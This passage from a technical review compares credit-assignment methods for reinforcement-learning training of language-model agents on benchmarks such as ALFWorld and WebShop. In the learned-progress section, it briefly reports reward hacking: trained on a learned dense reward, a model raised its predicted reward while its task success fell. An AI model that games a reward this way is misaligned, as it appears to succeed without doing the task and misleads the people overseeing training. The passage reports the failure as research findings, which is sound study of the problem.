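If a program matches states by that text alone, it compares two actions that the agent never had to choose between. Moving on has a return of 10 × 0.95⁶, or 7.35, and putting the egg down has a return of 10. With only these two steps in the group, the step advantages are −1 and +1, so the program penalises a correct decision because it came earlier in the task.

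He and colleagues call this problem *context inconsistency*. Their method, HGPO, uses several nested groups for each step. The largest contains every step with the same current state. Each further group requires one more past state to match, up to K past states, where K is the length of the history that the model sees. HGPO calculates an advantage in each group and takes a weighted average, with more weight on groups that share more history. With K = 2, the usual weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. In the egg episode, the state before the first visit to countertop 1 was an open fridge, and the state before the second was a microwave, so the groups that require matching history would separate the two visits.

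Stricter matching leaves fewer steps to compare. With K = 4, only 19% of ALFWorld steps and 9% of WebShop steps had a partner with the same full history, and training only on these steps failed when He and colleagues tried it. They also argue mathematically that the weighted average balances bias and noise better than either extreme. Their argument assumes that longer shared history always reduces bias and that the errors of the nested groups are uncorrelated. The second assumption cannot be right in general, because the smaller groups reuse steps from the larger ones. Without it, the upper limit on noise still holds, but the lower limit does not.

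HGPO improved on GiGPO more with the smaller model. With 1.5 billion parameters and K = 2, its success rate was 92.8% on ALFWorld and 71.5% on WebShop, against 90.2% and 66.5% for GiGPO in the same code. In ALFWorld's new rooms, the gain was 5.4 points. With 7 billion parameters and K = 4, HGPO gained 0.3 points on ALFWorld and 1.5 on WebShop, but scored 0.3 points lower in new rooms. He et al. suggest that the larger model takes fewer redundant steps, so its step comparisons have less error to correct.

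He and colleagues' experiments also cast doubt on the need for an episode advantage, which HGPO normally omits. When they reduced HGPO to plain state groups, leaving only GiGPO's step advantage, it reached 90.9% success on ALFWorld and 73.2% on WebShop, compared with 90.2% and 66.5% for full GiGPO in the same paper. Adding an episode advantage to HGPO lowered ALFWorld success from 92.8% to 88.2% but raised WebShop success from 71.5% to 76.8%. Feng and colleagues had found a large loss on every task without the episode advantage. The two papers used the same model but different versions of the code, so the value of the episode advantage remains unsettled.

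### Rare actions that happened to succeed

A state group can also be too small or too lopsided to show which action is better. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a state that eight attempts visited. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. The other took action B and succeeded.

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no discount, GiGPO gives each success +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. The average step advantage is +0.38 for B and −0.05 for A. The update therefore favours B, which appeared once, over A, which worked six times out of seven.

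Lopsided groups of this kind rose from 9% to 28% of state groups during training. This fits the pattern in Feng and colleagues' group sizes, since a model that has settled on a plan repeats its preferred action and only occasionally tries another.

The proposed remedy, ECPO, calculates credit for each distinct action instead of each step.

1. The program averages the returns of all steps that took the same action in the state.
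2. It pulls each average towards the mean of the whole state group, using (n × average + 2 × group mean) / (n + 2), where n is the number of steps. B's average falls from 1 to 0.917, and A's barely changes, from 0.857 to 0.861.
3. It subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation of the adjusted averages, which gives +1.34 for B and −0.45 for A.
4. It multiplies the result by a reliability weight. This weight is close to the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains.

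In this example, the division in step 3 magnifies the small difference that remains after the adjustment in step 2, so only the reliability weight protects the model. The choice between A and B explains only 2% of the variation, so the weight shrinks B's step advantage to about +0.03. The experiments also set a minimum weight of 0.5 for states that pass a stricter check. If this state qualified, B would still receive a step advantage of +0.67, more than under GiGPO.

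On ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO reached 87.5% success. Using only the action averages raised this to 89.8%, using only the reliability weight raised it to 89.6%, and the full method, ECPO, reached 92.7%. On WebShop, ECPO raised success from 64.6% to 71.9%. The gains were smaller with the 7-billion-parameter model, at 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop. The effect also varied by type of task. For moving two objects, success fell from 91.7% to 81.7% with the smaller model but rose from 79.2% to 93.3% with the larger one.

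More attempts per task should reduce the problem of lucky actions, and GiGPO improved from 71.9% with groups of four to 90.6% with groups of ten. ECPO still scored 3.9 points higher than GiGPO with groups of ten. Group size mattered more than ECPO's correction, but larger groups require more episodes unless training also uses fewer tasks.

### Credit that does not follow the episode's own outcome

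GiGPO, HGPO and ECPO compute a step's return from the outcome of its own episode, so a good step in a failed episode has a return of zero. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* that, early in ALFWorld training, 22.0% of steps in failed episodes made progress towards the goal, while 65.3% of steps in successful episodes did not.

Their method, GraphGPO, joins all eight attempts into one map. Each distinct state is a point, and each action is an arrow from one state to the next. The program finds the shortest route from every state to the goal, even if that route combines parts of several attempts. An action that leads to state s′ then earns

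10 × ω^(d(s′) + c)

where d(s′) is the distance from s′ to the goal, c is the cost of the action, and ω is a number between 0 and 1. If no attempt reached the goal from s′, the program sets d(s′) to one more than the longest known distance. It then compares the actions that leave the same state, as GiGPO does, and keeps the episode advantage as well.

The successful egg episode reached countertop 2 after four actions and needed six more. Suppose another attempt went straight to countertop 2 and then ran out of steps. GiGPO would give its first action a return of zero. GraphGPO would give that action more graph credit than the successful attempt's first action, because it led to a state six steps from the goal, while the successful attempt's first action, going to the fridge, led to a state nine steps away.

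This method still needs at least one success in the group, because otherwise no state has a known route to the goal. It must also match states correctly. If the program matched states only by their text, countertop 1 would appear to be one step from the goal even for a model with no egg. Cheng and colleagues can include the history in the definition of a state, which avoids these false shortcuts but makes matches rarer. Their proof that better actions get higher advantages assumes an environment without randomness, but in Frozen Lake, a lucky slip could make a poor move look like a shortcut.

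Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, build the same kind of map but use averages instead of shortest routes. The value of a state is the average discounted return over every visit to it, by any attempt. Their method, G2PO, scores an action in two ways. It compares the value of the next state with the values that other actions from the same state led to. It also calculates the gain in value,

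δ = V(next state) − V(current state)

and standardises this gain across all the actions in all eight attempts. An action that greatly improves the chance of success therefore scores higher than a slightly better choice in an unimportant state, a difference that GiGPO's local division can hide.

This δ has the same form as the one in PPO when the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1. In effect, G2PO builds a small critic, a table of averages from eight episodes, and discards it after the update. G2PO improved success over GRPO by up to 22.2 points on ALFWorld and 14.4 on WebShop. GiGPO's largest gains over GRPO were 13.9 and 10.6, but those figures come from a different paper.

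### Matching on progress as well as state

*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both mismatched states and scarce evidence. Its method, MCGPO, adds a training objective to GraphGPO. It treats two situations as comparable only if they have the same state summary and the same progress on a checklist for the task. In ALFWorld, for example, this separates two empty-handed visits to a countertop when one came after the model had found and moved an object.

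The program splits the eight attempts into two groups of four. In one group, it looks for pairs of attempts that took different actions in comparable situations. It uses the final outcomes of the other group to decide which action was better, then swaps the groups' roles. This prevents a lucky success from counting as evidence for the action taken in that same attempt. The new objective makes the better action more likely relative to the worse one, with more weight when the difference in success is large and more attempts support it.

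Such evidence is scarce. Three WebShop runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced 1,990 usable pairs in 750 updates, fewer than three for every 128 episodes. In 78% of the pairs, the less common action had been tried only once. The preferences were still informative. The attempt with the preferred action succeeded and the other failed in 1,093 pairs, the reverse happened in 124, and the outcomes were equal in the remaining 773.

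MCGPO outscored GraphGPO by 0.5 to 1.5 points with Qwen2.5. With Qwen3 on WebShop, the gain was 4.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model. MCGPO scored higher in all six pairs of Qwen3 runs. Using the same half of the attempts both to find pairs and to judge them lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 2.3 to 2.4 points, so using separate halves appears to help.

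On WebShop, MCGPO also uses more information than GiGPO. Its checklist draws on the program that scores purchases, which has access to the attributes, options and price that the request calls for. Giving GraphGPO the same information as extra reward helped less, and that version finished 8.3 points below MCGPO in single runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The next table lists the gains in success rate. The comparisons in the GraphGPO row are the weakest, because Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained GraphGPO for 250 updates, while the better published GiGPO result comes from 150 updates.

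| Method | Compared with | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGPO, two past steps | GiGPO, same paper | +2.6 | +2.2 | +5.0 | +0.9 |
| HGPO, four past steps | GiGPO, same paper | +1.6 | +0.3 | +4.9 | +1.5 |
| ECPO | GiGPO, same paper | +5.2 | +1.1 | +7.3 | +2.3 |
| GraphGPO | GiGPO, published | +5.9 | +4.0 | +9.6 | +5.5 |
| MCGPO | GraphGPO, same paper | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

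### The case for a learned critic

In *Turn-PPO*, Li and colleagues argue that researchers should go back to a critic instead of repairing group comparisons. The environment's replies add randomness the model can't control, so the average of a few attempts is a noisy baseline. The turns in an episode also contribute unequally to the result. A critic can give each turn its own baseline and needs only one attempt per task, so a batch of the same size can cover many more tasks.

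Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models on WebShop and Sokoban, using code based on RAGEN. GRPO training often collapsed abruptly, most often when Qwen3 wrote long reasoning. The researchers tried three fixes for that case on WebShop.

- They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, in case the division was causing large swings in the advantages. Training still crashed.
- They removed the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, in case it was constraining learning too much. Training still crashed.
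- They played more tasks with fewer attempts at each, keeping the total number of episodes the same. The crash came later, but it still came.

They also plotted the standard deviation of the rewards and concluded that collapsing entropy was probably not the main cause. They blame the uniform advantage and the noise in group comparisons, which they think make the model train too much on easy turns.

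The three repairs do not test this explanation directly because they did not change how GRPO divides credit among turns. Li and colleagues' evidence comes from replacing GRPO with two versions of PPO: the usual token-level version and their own turn-PPO, which predicts one value per reply.

The argument for turn-PPO is that a token-level critic faces two very different kinds of change, because the text grows by one token at a time within a reply but by a whole observation between replies. Turn-PPO avoids this by using the critic's prediction at the end of each observation and giving the whole reply one advantage.

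It also makes discounting practical. With γ at 0.99, a reward ten turns away keeps 90% of its value, but a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps only 0.004%. Li and colleagues therefore had to keep both γ and λ at 1 for token-level PPO, while turn-PPO worked best with γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9.

| Average reward | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
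| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Where GRPO did not crash, the critic made little difference, between −0.01 and +0.03. Its main benefit was keeping training stable in the other three cases. Turning off Qwen3's reasoning raised the WebShop reward by 0.25 with turn-PPO, far more than any change of algorithm did. The Sokoban rewards are also low. If they follow RAGEN's scheme, which gives 10 for a solved puzzle, an average of 3.74 suggests that most attempts failed.

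The WebShop comparison varies both the algorithm and the number of different tasks in each batch. GRPO's batch of 256 episodes covered 16 tasks, while PPO's covered 256 different tasks. On Sokoban, both methods used 16 attempts per task, so task variety cannot explain why only GRPO crashed there.

Part of turn-PPO's stability may also come from clipping the change in probability of a whole reply. This change is the product of the changes for the reply's tokens, so if each token in a 100-token reply becomes 0.2% more likely, the reply becomes 22% more likely and passes the usual limit of 20%. Li and colleagues found that clipping occurred far more often in turn-PPO than in token-level PPO and suggest that this prevents unstable updates. Testing GRPO with the same clipping would show how much of the benefit depends on the critic.

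A learned critic also adds settings to tune, including its own learning rate. Li and colleagues found that even slight changes to the learning rate of the model or the critic could make training unstable or cause it to fail completely. The critic's rate had to be five to ten times the model's, and they settled on 10⁻⁵ for the critic and 10⁻⁶ for the model.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Feng and colleagues found the opposite on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where PPO reached 54.4% and GRPO 72.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO led by 80.4% to 77.6%. On WebShop, PPO also trailed with the smaller model and led with the larger one. PPO's leads with the larger model were less than 3 points, and He and colleagues found GRPO ahead on ALFWorld, by 78.6% to 77.1%.

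The learning rates do not explain the difference, because both teams used 10⁻⁵ for the critic and 10⁻⁶ for the model. However, Feng and colleagues gave every method the same settings, and PPO is so sensitive to settings that it might have needed its own.

Task length is a more likely reason. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 steps, and the critic has to learn from the final reward which early situations are promising. Li and colleagues tested only shorter tasks. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks and the larger model 14.8%. At those rates, a batch of 128 episodes would contain about five successes for the small model and 19 for the large one. In the Sudoku experiments described earlier, PPO also did well on short puzzles and failed on long ones. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by varying only the critic or only the length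 of ALFWorld episodes.

The form of the input may explain why GRPO crashed in one set-up and not in the other. Li and colleagues' model reads the whole history of the episode, which Qwen3's long reasoning makes longer. Feng and colleagues show the model only its last two steps and cap each reply at 512 tokens. In their GRPO runs, they also penalized drift from the reference copy ten times as strongly. Li and colleagues tried removing this penalty but do not report strengthening it.

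GRPO does not always crash on Sokoban. In Feng and colleagues' image version, it solved 67.1% of puzzles with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. That experiment used a different model and different code, so it does not identify the cause of the crashes, but it does show that a crash in one set-up is weak evidence about GRPO in general. RAGEN's experiments also support this, since PPO was steadier than GRPO on some games and less steady on Frozen Lake.

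### What a shared benchmark allows

Most of the ALFWorld and WebShop papers use the same reward scheme and the same batch of 128 episodes, which makes comparisons within one paper fairly clean. Scores from different papers are still not interchangeable, as the results for GiGPO show. All the scores below come from the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

| Source of the GiGPO result | Set-up | Success rate |
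|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Original code, two past steps | 86.7% |
| He and colleagues | Older code, two past steps | 85.4% |
| He and colleagues | Newer code, two past steps | 90.2% |
| He and colleagues | Newer code, four past steps | 93.3% |
| *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* | Feng and colleagues' training settings | 87.5% |

The same algorithm scores between 85.4% and 93.3%, a wider range than any ALFWorld gain in the earlier table of successors. He et al. attribute the rise from 85.4% to 90.2% to updates to the software framework, not to the algorithm. Their main table compares the newer GiGPO and HGPO results with the published GRPO figure of 72.8%, which came from the older code. If the updates would also have improved GRPO, this comparison exaggerates the gap between GRPO and the others. They also allowed 30 steps per WebShop episode instead of 15.

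The number of updates also varies, from 150 for GiGPO to 160 for HGPO and 250 for MCGPO. MCGPO's learning curves show how much the stopping point can matter. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, MCGPO led GraphGPO by 7.6 points on WebShop and 3.5 on ALFWorld after 100 updates, but by only 1.1 and 1.0 at the end of training. MCGPO learned faster, but stopping at 100 updates would have made its reported WebShop gain about seven times as large.

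Most papers report three seeds, but these can be training seeds or test seeds. Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained three separate models for each setting. He and colleagues describe their three seeds as test seeds, so their standard deviations may show only how much a trained model's score varies between tests. That variation will be small with a validation set of 512 episodes, even if a second training run would give quite different results.

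Three training runs are also few for establishing the gains reported for the later methods. On WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, MCGPO beat GraphGPO by 0.5 points, but the standard deviation across MCGPO's own runs was 5.0. GiGPO's gains over GRPO are too large to be explained by this kind of noise, but the order of its successors could be due to it. A fair ranking would need the same code, the same number of updates and several training runs for each method, including turn-PPO.

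## Benchmark comparisons of dense step rewards

When every attempt in a group fails and none receives a penalty, a dense reward can still distinguish the attempts, unlike the group-based methods above. The score for each step can come from milestones that the game reports, a program that measures progress, a model trained to predict the outcome, or a language model that judges the steps afterwards. These sources differ in the resources they require and in how easily a model can earn the reward without doing the task.

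### Milestones that the game reports

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often GRPO fails to reward partial progress in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld. After 150 iterations, 39% of the model's episodes reached at least one milestone, such as picking up or heating an object, and then failed. GRPO gave these episodes the same reward as attempts that achieved nothing.

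Their method, BEACON, turns milestones into step credit.

1. A program reads the game's replies and records each milestone. In WebShop, a milestone is a page change that brings the model closer to the target product.
2. The program cuts each episode into segments that end at milestones.
3. Each action in a completed segment earns R × 0.95ᵈ, where R is the milestone reward and d is the number of steps left until the milestone. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing.
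4. The program subtracts the segment's average reward per step, taken over all attempts in the group that reached the same milestone.
5. It adds the result to GRPO's episode advantage.

In the egg episode, the model took the egg with its fifth action. If R is 1, the five actions earn 0.81, 0.86, 0.90, 0.95 and 1. Suppose a second attempt went straight to countertop 2, took an egg and later ran out of steps. Its two actions earn 0.95 and 1. The average reward per step is 0.90 in the first attempt and 0.975 in the second, and the mean of these two averages is 0.94. Going to the fridge, which held no egg, gets a segment credit of −0.13. Taking the egg gets +0.06 in both attempts, although the second failed.

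The rule rewards closeness to a milestone, which is not quite the same as usefulness. If every attempt took the direct route, walking to the countertop would get −0.025, even though every attempt requires it.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, BEACON completed 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.1% for GiGPO and 72.8% for GRPO. On ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, BEACON completed 45.3%, GiGPO 25.8% and GRPO 21.1%. The next table shows the results when Wang, Yan and colleagues changed parts of the method.

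| Version of BEACON, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half of the milestones dropped | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Random positions used as milestones | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Reward only for the action that reaches the milestone | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Equal reward for every action in a segment | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| No segment credit (standard GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
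| No episode advantage | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Random milestones barely beat GRPO, so the gain comes from the information in the milestones, not from cutting episodes into pieces. Without the episode advantage (last row), ALFWorld success fell to 23.4%, far below GRPO. Wang, Yan and colleagues explain that segment credit alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. The drop was much smaller in WebShop, where the milestones lead more directly to the right purchase.

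### Progress scores from an answer key

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) scores the model's work after every turn instead of at a few milestones. It generates long computer tasks backwards from a known answer. In one task, a program creates a shop's complete, correct records, writes them to files and then damages the files in known ways. The model has to repair the data and build a clean database. The program keeps the correct records, so it can check each stage of the job.

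The progress score, Φ, is a weighted sum of stage scores and runs from 0 to 1. A stage's score cannot exceed the lowest score among the stages it depends on. Suppose three stages in a chain have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the model's files score 1, 0.5 and 0.9. The third stage counts as 0.5, so Φ is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.65. This cap prevents a model from getting much credit for a late stage built on faulty earlier work.

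The reward for a turn is 0.25 times the change in Φ, so damaging finished work costs points. Over a whole attempt, the rewards add up to

R(τ) = (1 if the submitted work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

The shaping theorem requires the final potential Φ to be zero, but Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final Φ so that failed attempts can earn different rewards. A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, but training can still favour safe partial progress. A risky approach that passes 10% of the time and otherwise leaves nothing usable earns 0.125 on average, while a cautious approach that always reaches Φ = 0.8 but never passes earns 0.2.

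To assign credit, the program gives each turn its *reward-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, and standardises it against the same turn number in the other attempts in the group. Reward-to-go shrinks as an attempt proceeds because it leaves out progress already made. For example, an attempt that ends at Φ = 0.8 without passing has a reward-to-go of 0.2 at its first turn and only 0.025 once Φ has reached 0.7. If the program compared each turn with an average over all turns, later turns would score poorly merely because they came late.

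Hu and colleagues tested four reward designs on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. They used the computing and maths part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Its graded score gives partial marks.

| Training reward, 9 billion parameters | Average graded score | Attempts that fully solve the task | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | GPU-hours per update |
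|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Final reward only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Change in progress, standardised without regard to turn | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| Progress score itself, added at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |
| Change in progress, standardised by turn | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |

The dense reward beat the final reward alone by 0.04 in graded score, but full solutions rose only from 6% to 7% of attempts. The share of tasks solved at least once rose from 6% to 11%, which fits an increase from one task to two on a test of 18. The clearest result is that training on the final reward alone produced no gain.

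Adding the progress score Φ directly to the reward gave the same average score but longer episodes, and more of them ran out of space before the model submitted its work. A turn that changes nothing in a workspace with Φ = 0.8 still earns 0.8, and its advantage is positive whenever the other attempts have made less progress by the same turn. Rewarding the change in Φ instead would give that turn nothing. Adding Φ directly also gives earlier turns no credit for the later progress they made possible.

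After training, the 27-billion-parameter model fully solved the task in 16% of attempts, up from 12%, and solved 28% of tasks at least once in five attempts, up from 17%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also scored 28% on the second measure in the same small test. The baseline is the untrained version of the model, so the gains combine the effects of the new tasks and the dense reward.

### Learned progress estimates and the reward swap

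Most environments have no reference solutions, so SPA-RL (2025) learns step rewards from finished episodes. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach.

1. Collect episodes and their final rewards.
2. Attach a small network to a language model, so that it reads the situation and the action at each step and outputs a number between −1 and 1.
3. Add up the numbers for an episode and treat the sum as a prediction of the final reward.
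4. Train the network to reduce the squared error of that prediction, then use its outputs as step rewards.

Training requires no labels for individual steps, but the target constrains only the sum of the step rewards. For a successful ten-step episode, ten rewards of 0.1 fit the target as well as a single reward of 1 on the last step. The network must learn which steps matter from patterns across many episodes.

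Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop with dense step rewards alone. The average dense reward rose steadily throughout the run, while the success rate rose at first and then fell. The model had learned to earn a high predicted reward instead of buying the right product. GRPO summed the step rewards into one score per episode, so this failure came from the rewards themselves and not from how they were divided among steps.

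Verma describes a similar divergence, in which a reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For such cases, Verma advises giving the added rewards only when the answer is correct.

RSPO uses the dense reward only to find new behaviour. Each cycle has four stages.

1. The program copies the current model and trains the copy on the dense reward for three updates.
2. The copy plays a batch of episodes.
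3. The program replaces the dense rewards in those episodes with the real outcomes and stores the episodes.
4. The original model trains for three updates on real outcomes only. In each update, 14 of the 16 tasks come from its own episodes and two from the store, which supplies the episodes with the highest rewards first.

If the dense reward teaches the copy bad behaviour, its failed episodes get low scores in the store and are rarely used for training. The stored episodes also need a different clipping rule. Suppose the copy gave a token a probability of 0.25 and the original model gives it 0.5. The ratio of the original model's probability to the copy's starts at 2, so the usual limit of 1.2 would block any increase in a successful token's probability. RSPO centres the limits on the starting ratio, which here gives a range of 1.8 to 2.2.

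With the smaller model, adding RSPO to GRPO raised success by 5.7 points on ALFWorld and 5.5 on WebShop. RSPO also improved PPO and GiGPO, with gains in all 12 combinations of algorithm, task and model size. In an ablation on WebShop, RSPO with GRPO reached 70.6%. Training RSPO's model copy on real outcomes instead of the dense reward gave 64.1%, slightly below plain GRPO's 65.1%, and replaying the model's own old episodes gave 57.0%. The dense reward was therefore useful, although it was a poor training target by itself. Choosing stored episodes at random gave 12.8%, because most early episodes were failures.

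The final model and the baselines each receive 150 updates, but the final model's copies receive about 150 more and play extra episodes. The comparison therefore matches the amount of data in the final model's updates but not total compute.

### Judging actions in hindsight

Once an episode is over, the outcome can help to judge the steps. *Hindsight credit assignment*, a theory from 2019, asks how much more likely an action looks when one knows the outcome:

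ρ = P(action | situation, success) / P(action | situation)

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. In the earlier example, picking up the egg raised the chance of finishing from 40% to 70%, so ρ is 1.75. An action that doesn't change the chance of success has a ratio of 1.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) present HCAPO in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a method that uses the language model itself to estimate the ratio.

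1. The program adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and computes how probable the model now finds each action it took.
2. It divides each action's score by the average score in the episode and limits the result to a fixed range. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 become 1.125, 1.125 and 0.75.
3. It multiplies the episode's discounted final reward by this ratio to get a value for each step.
4. It standardises these values within the group, sets negative ones in successful episodes to zero and adds them to GRPO's episode advantage.

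The extra work takes 8.3% of training time because the model only scores text that already exists. Step 2 departs from the theory, which divides by the action's probability without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO's version can give a high ratio to an action that was easy to predict anyway, such as opening the microwave after walking to it. Failed episodes with a reward of zero also get a value of zero at every step, as in GiGPO.

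*GraphHCA* (2026) avoids the extra scoring. It pools the attempts in a group into a graph, as GraphGPO and G2PO do, and estimates the ratio from how often attempts succeed from each state.

In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026), Yao, Huang and colleagues have the model read the whole record of an episode and mark each of its actions +1 or −1. Without calibration, these marks were strongly biased. The model approved 81% of its "inventory" actions, which only list what the player is carrying, and after training on the uncalibrated marks, such actions made up 24.28% of all its actions.

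The full method, MISE, therefore adds a calibration reward:

r = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × |real score − self-rating|, 0, 1) − 1

Both scores run from 0 to 1. If the model earned 0.2 of the available points, the calibration reward is −1 for a self-rating of 0.8 and +1 for a self-rating of 0.3. Across a cooking game, ScienceWorld and WebShop, Llama-3-8B averaged 22.3% test success after PPO, 27.4% with uncalibrated verdicts and 30.5% with MISE. Yao, Huang and colleagues did not compare MISE with GRPO or GiGPO. The calibration checks only the episode's total, so errors on individual actions can cancel out.

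### How much the gains depend on the baseline

Three of these methods have results on the same models and tasks. The table gives their success rates, using the better published version of GiGPO in each column.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, published | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GRPO, rerun for RSPO | 69.0% | 78.4% | 65.1% | 68.5% |
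| GiGPO, published | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO, rerun for RSPO | 88.8% | 92.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 79.7% |
| RSPO with GiGPO | 90.4% | 95.3% | 75.3% | 77.3% |

HCAPO scores 7.7 to 14.2 points higher than the published GRPO results but about the same as GiGPO, which assigns credit to steps without hindsight scoring. Tan and colleagues took their baseline figures from earlier papers. BEACON's baselines also match the published ones to the decimal, which suggests they are not new runs.

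Baseline scores taken from earlier papers can change the size of a method's lead. On WebShop, a rerun of GRPO scored 8.3 points higher than the published run with the same small model, so BEACON's lead over GRPO is 18.8 points against the published score but 10.5 against the rerun. BEACON's lead over GiGPO is more consistent, at 2.1 to 8.2 points against the reruns. BEACON and RSPO with GiGPO score within 2.4 points of each other in every column, although BEACON uses milestones and RSPO uses a learned reward.

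### Keeping the outcome reward intact

A judge model can score steps in tasks that have neither milestones nor an answer key. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for adding these scores to GRPO without distorting what the model learns from the outcome.

- The program can compute the score locally, from the task and the interaction so far.
- The episode keeps its original outcome reward.
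- The step scores average zero across the group, using the same weights for tokens and episodes as GRPO's update.

If most steps earned a positive score, the update would reinforce almost everything the model did. ProCAP therefore averages the scores over the tokens in each episode, averages the episodes with equal weight regardless of length, and subtracts the result from every step's score. If this group average is 0.3, a step with a score of 0.5 receives +0.2 and a step with a score of 0.1 receives −0.2.

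The scores come from a frozen 27-billion-parameter judge, which reads up to five earlier turns. It labels whether a turn makes progress, uses known information correctly and follows the task's requirements. In one example, the model must remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one playlist but loses track of a second one it has already seen. The turn earns +0.5 for progress and −0.6 for misusing information, or −0.1 in total. Breaking a core requirement sets the score to −0.9 whatever else the turn achieved. A program also lowers the score of turns that cause errors.

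These rules reduce the distortion but do not remove it. When every attempt in a group has the same outcome, the judge's scores alone determine the task update, so the model also learns the judge's mistakes. Unlike potential-based rewards, zero-average scores do not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Zhong and colleagues trained on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, and ClawGym, a set of office and technical tasks. They also tested on PinchBench, which they left out of training.

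| Average score over the three benchmarks | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.3 | 55.2 |
| G2PO, which compares shared states | 40.5 | 53.7 |
| TRIAGE, a judge that gives one label per turn | 44.5 | 59.7 |
| ProCAP | 50.4 | 65.1 |

G2PO did worse than GRPO at both model sizes, although the G2PO paper reports large gains on ALFWorld and WebShop. Zhong and colleagues note that attempts at open-ended tasks may rarely pass through identical states, which leaves little to compare. TRIAGE used the same judge as ProCAP and still fell below GRPO with the smaller model, so results also depend on how a method turns the judge's verdicts into credit. ProCAP's judge agreed with reference labels written by another AI model on about 74% of checks.

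### When the compute is equal

Most of these comparisons give each method the same number of updates. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave each method the same number of generated tokens or the same training time. They tested short maths problems answered in a single reply, not agent tasks, but theirs is still the most careful comparison that accounts for compute, with 1,668 runs and hypotheses fixed in advance.

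The study's main dense reward credits each part of a solution with the change in the estimated chance of success from its start to its end. To estimate that chance, the program cuts each solution at five points, samples four continuations from each cut, and calculates the share that reach the right answer. If two of four continuations succeed from one cut and three of four from the next, the text in between receives +0.25.

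The dense method used 91% of its generated tokens on continuations, so it made only 50 updates with 12.25 million tokens, while standard GRPO made 584. The dense reward scored 1.5 points higher than standard GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B after equal numbers of updates, but lower when both methods had the same token budget.

| Continuations from each cut | Accuracy against GRPO, equal tokens | Accuracy against GRPO, equal training time |
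|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.3 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

The gap is smaller when measured by training time because a computer can generate many continuations at once, without calculating gradients for them. A small learned critic used less compute and came within a point of GRPO at equal tokens, but its two versions trailed by 1.2 and 0.7 points at equal training time.

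Singh and colleagues also found that the dense update agreed closely with an independent estimate of the gradient that improves accuracy. But in a separate set of runs, giving the dense reward a large weight lowered performance by 12.4 points. Doubling GRPO's initial learning rate produced about the same gain as their best method for choosing training problems, which shows how easily a poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look good.

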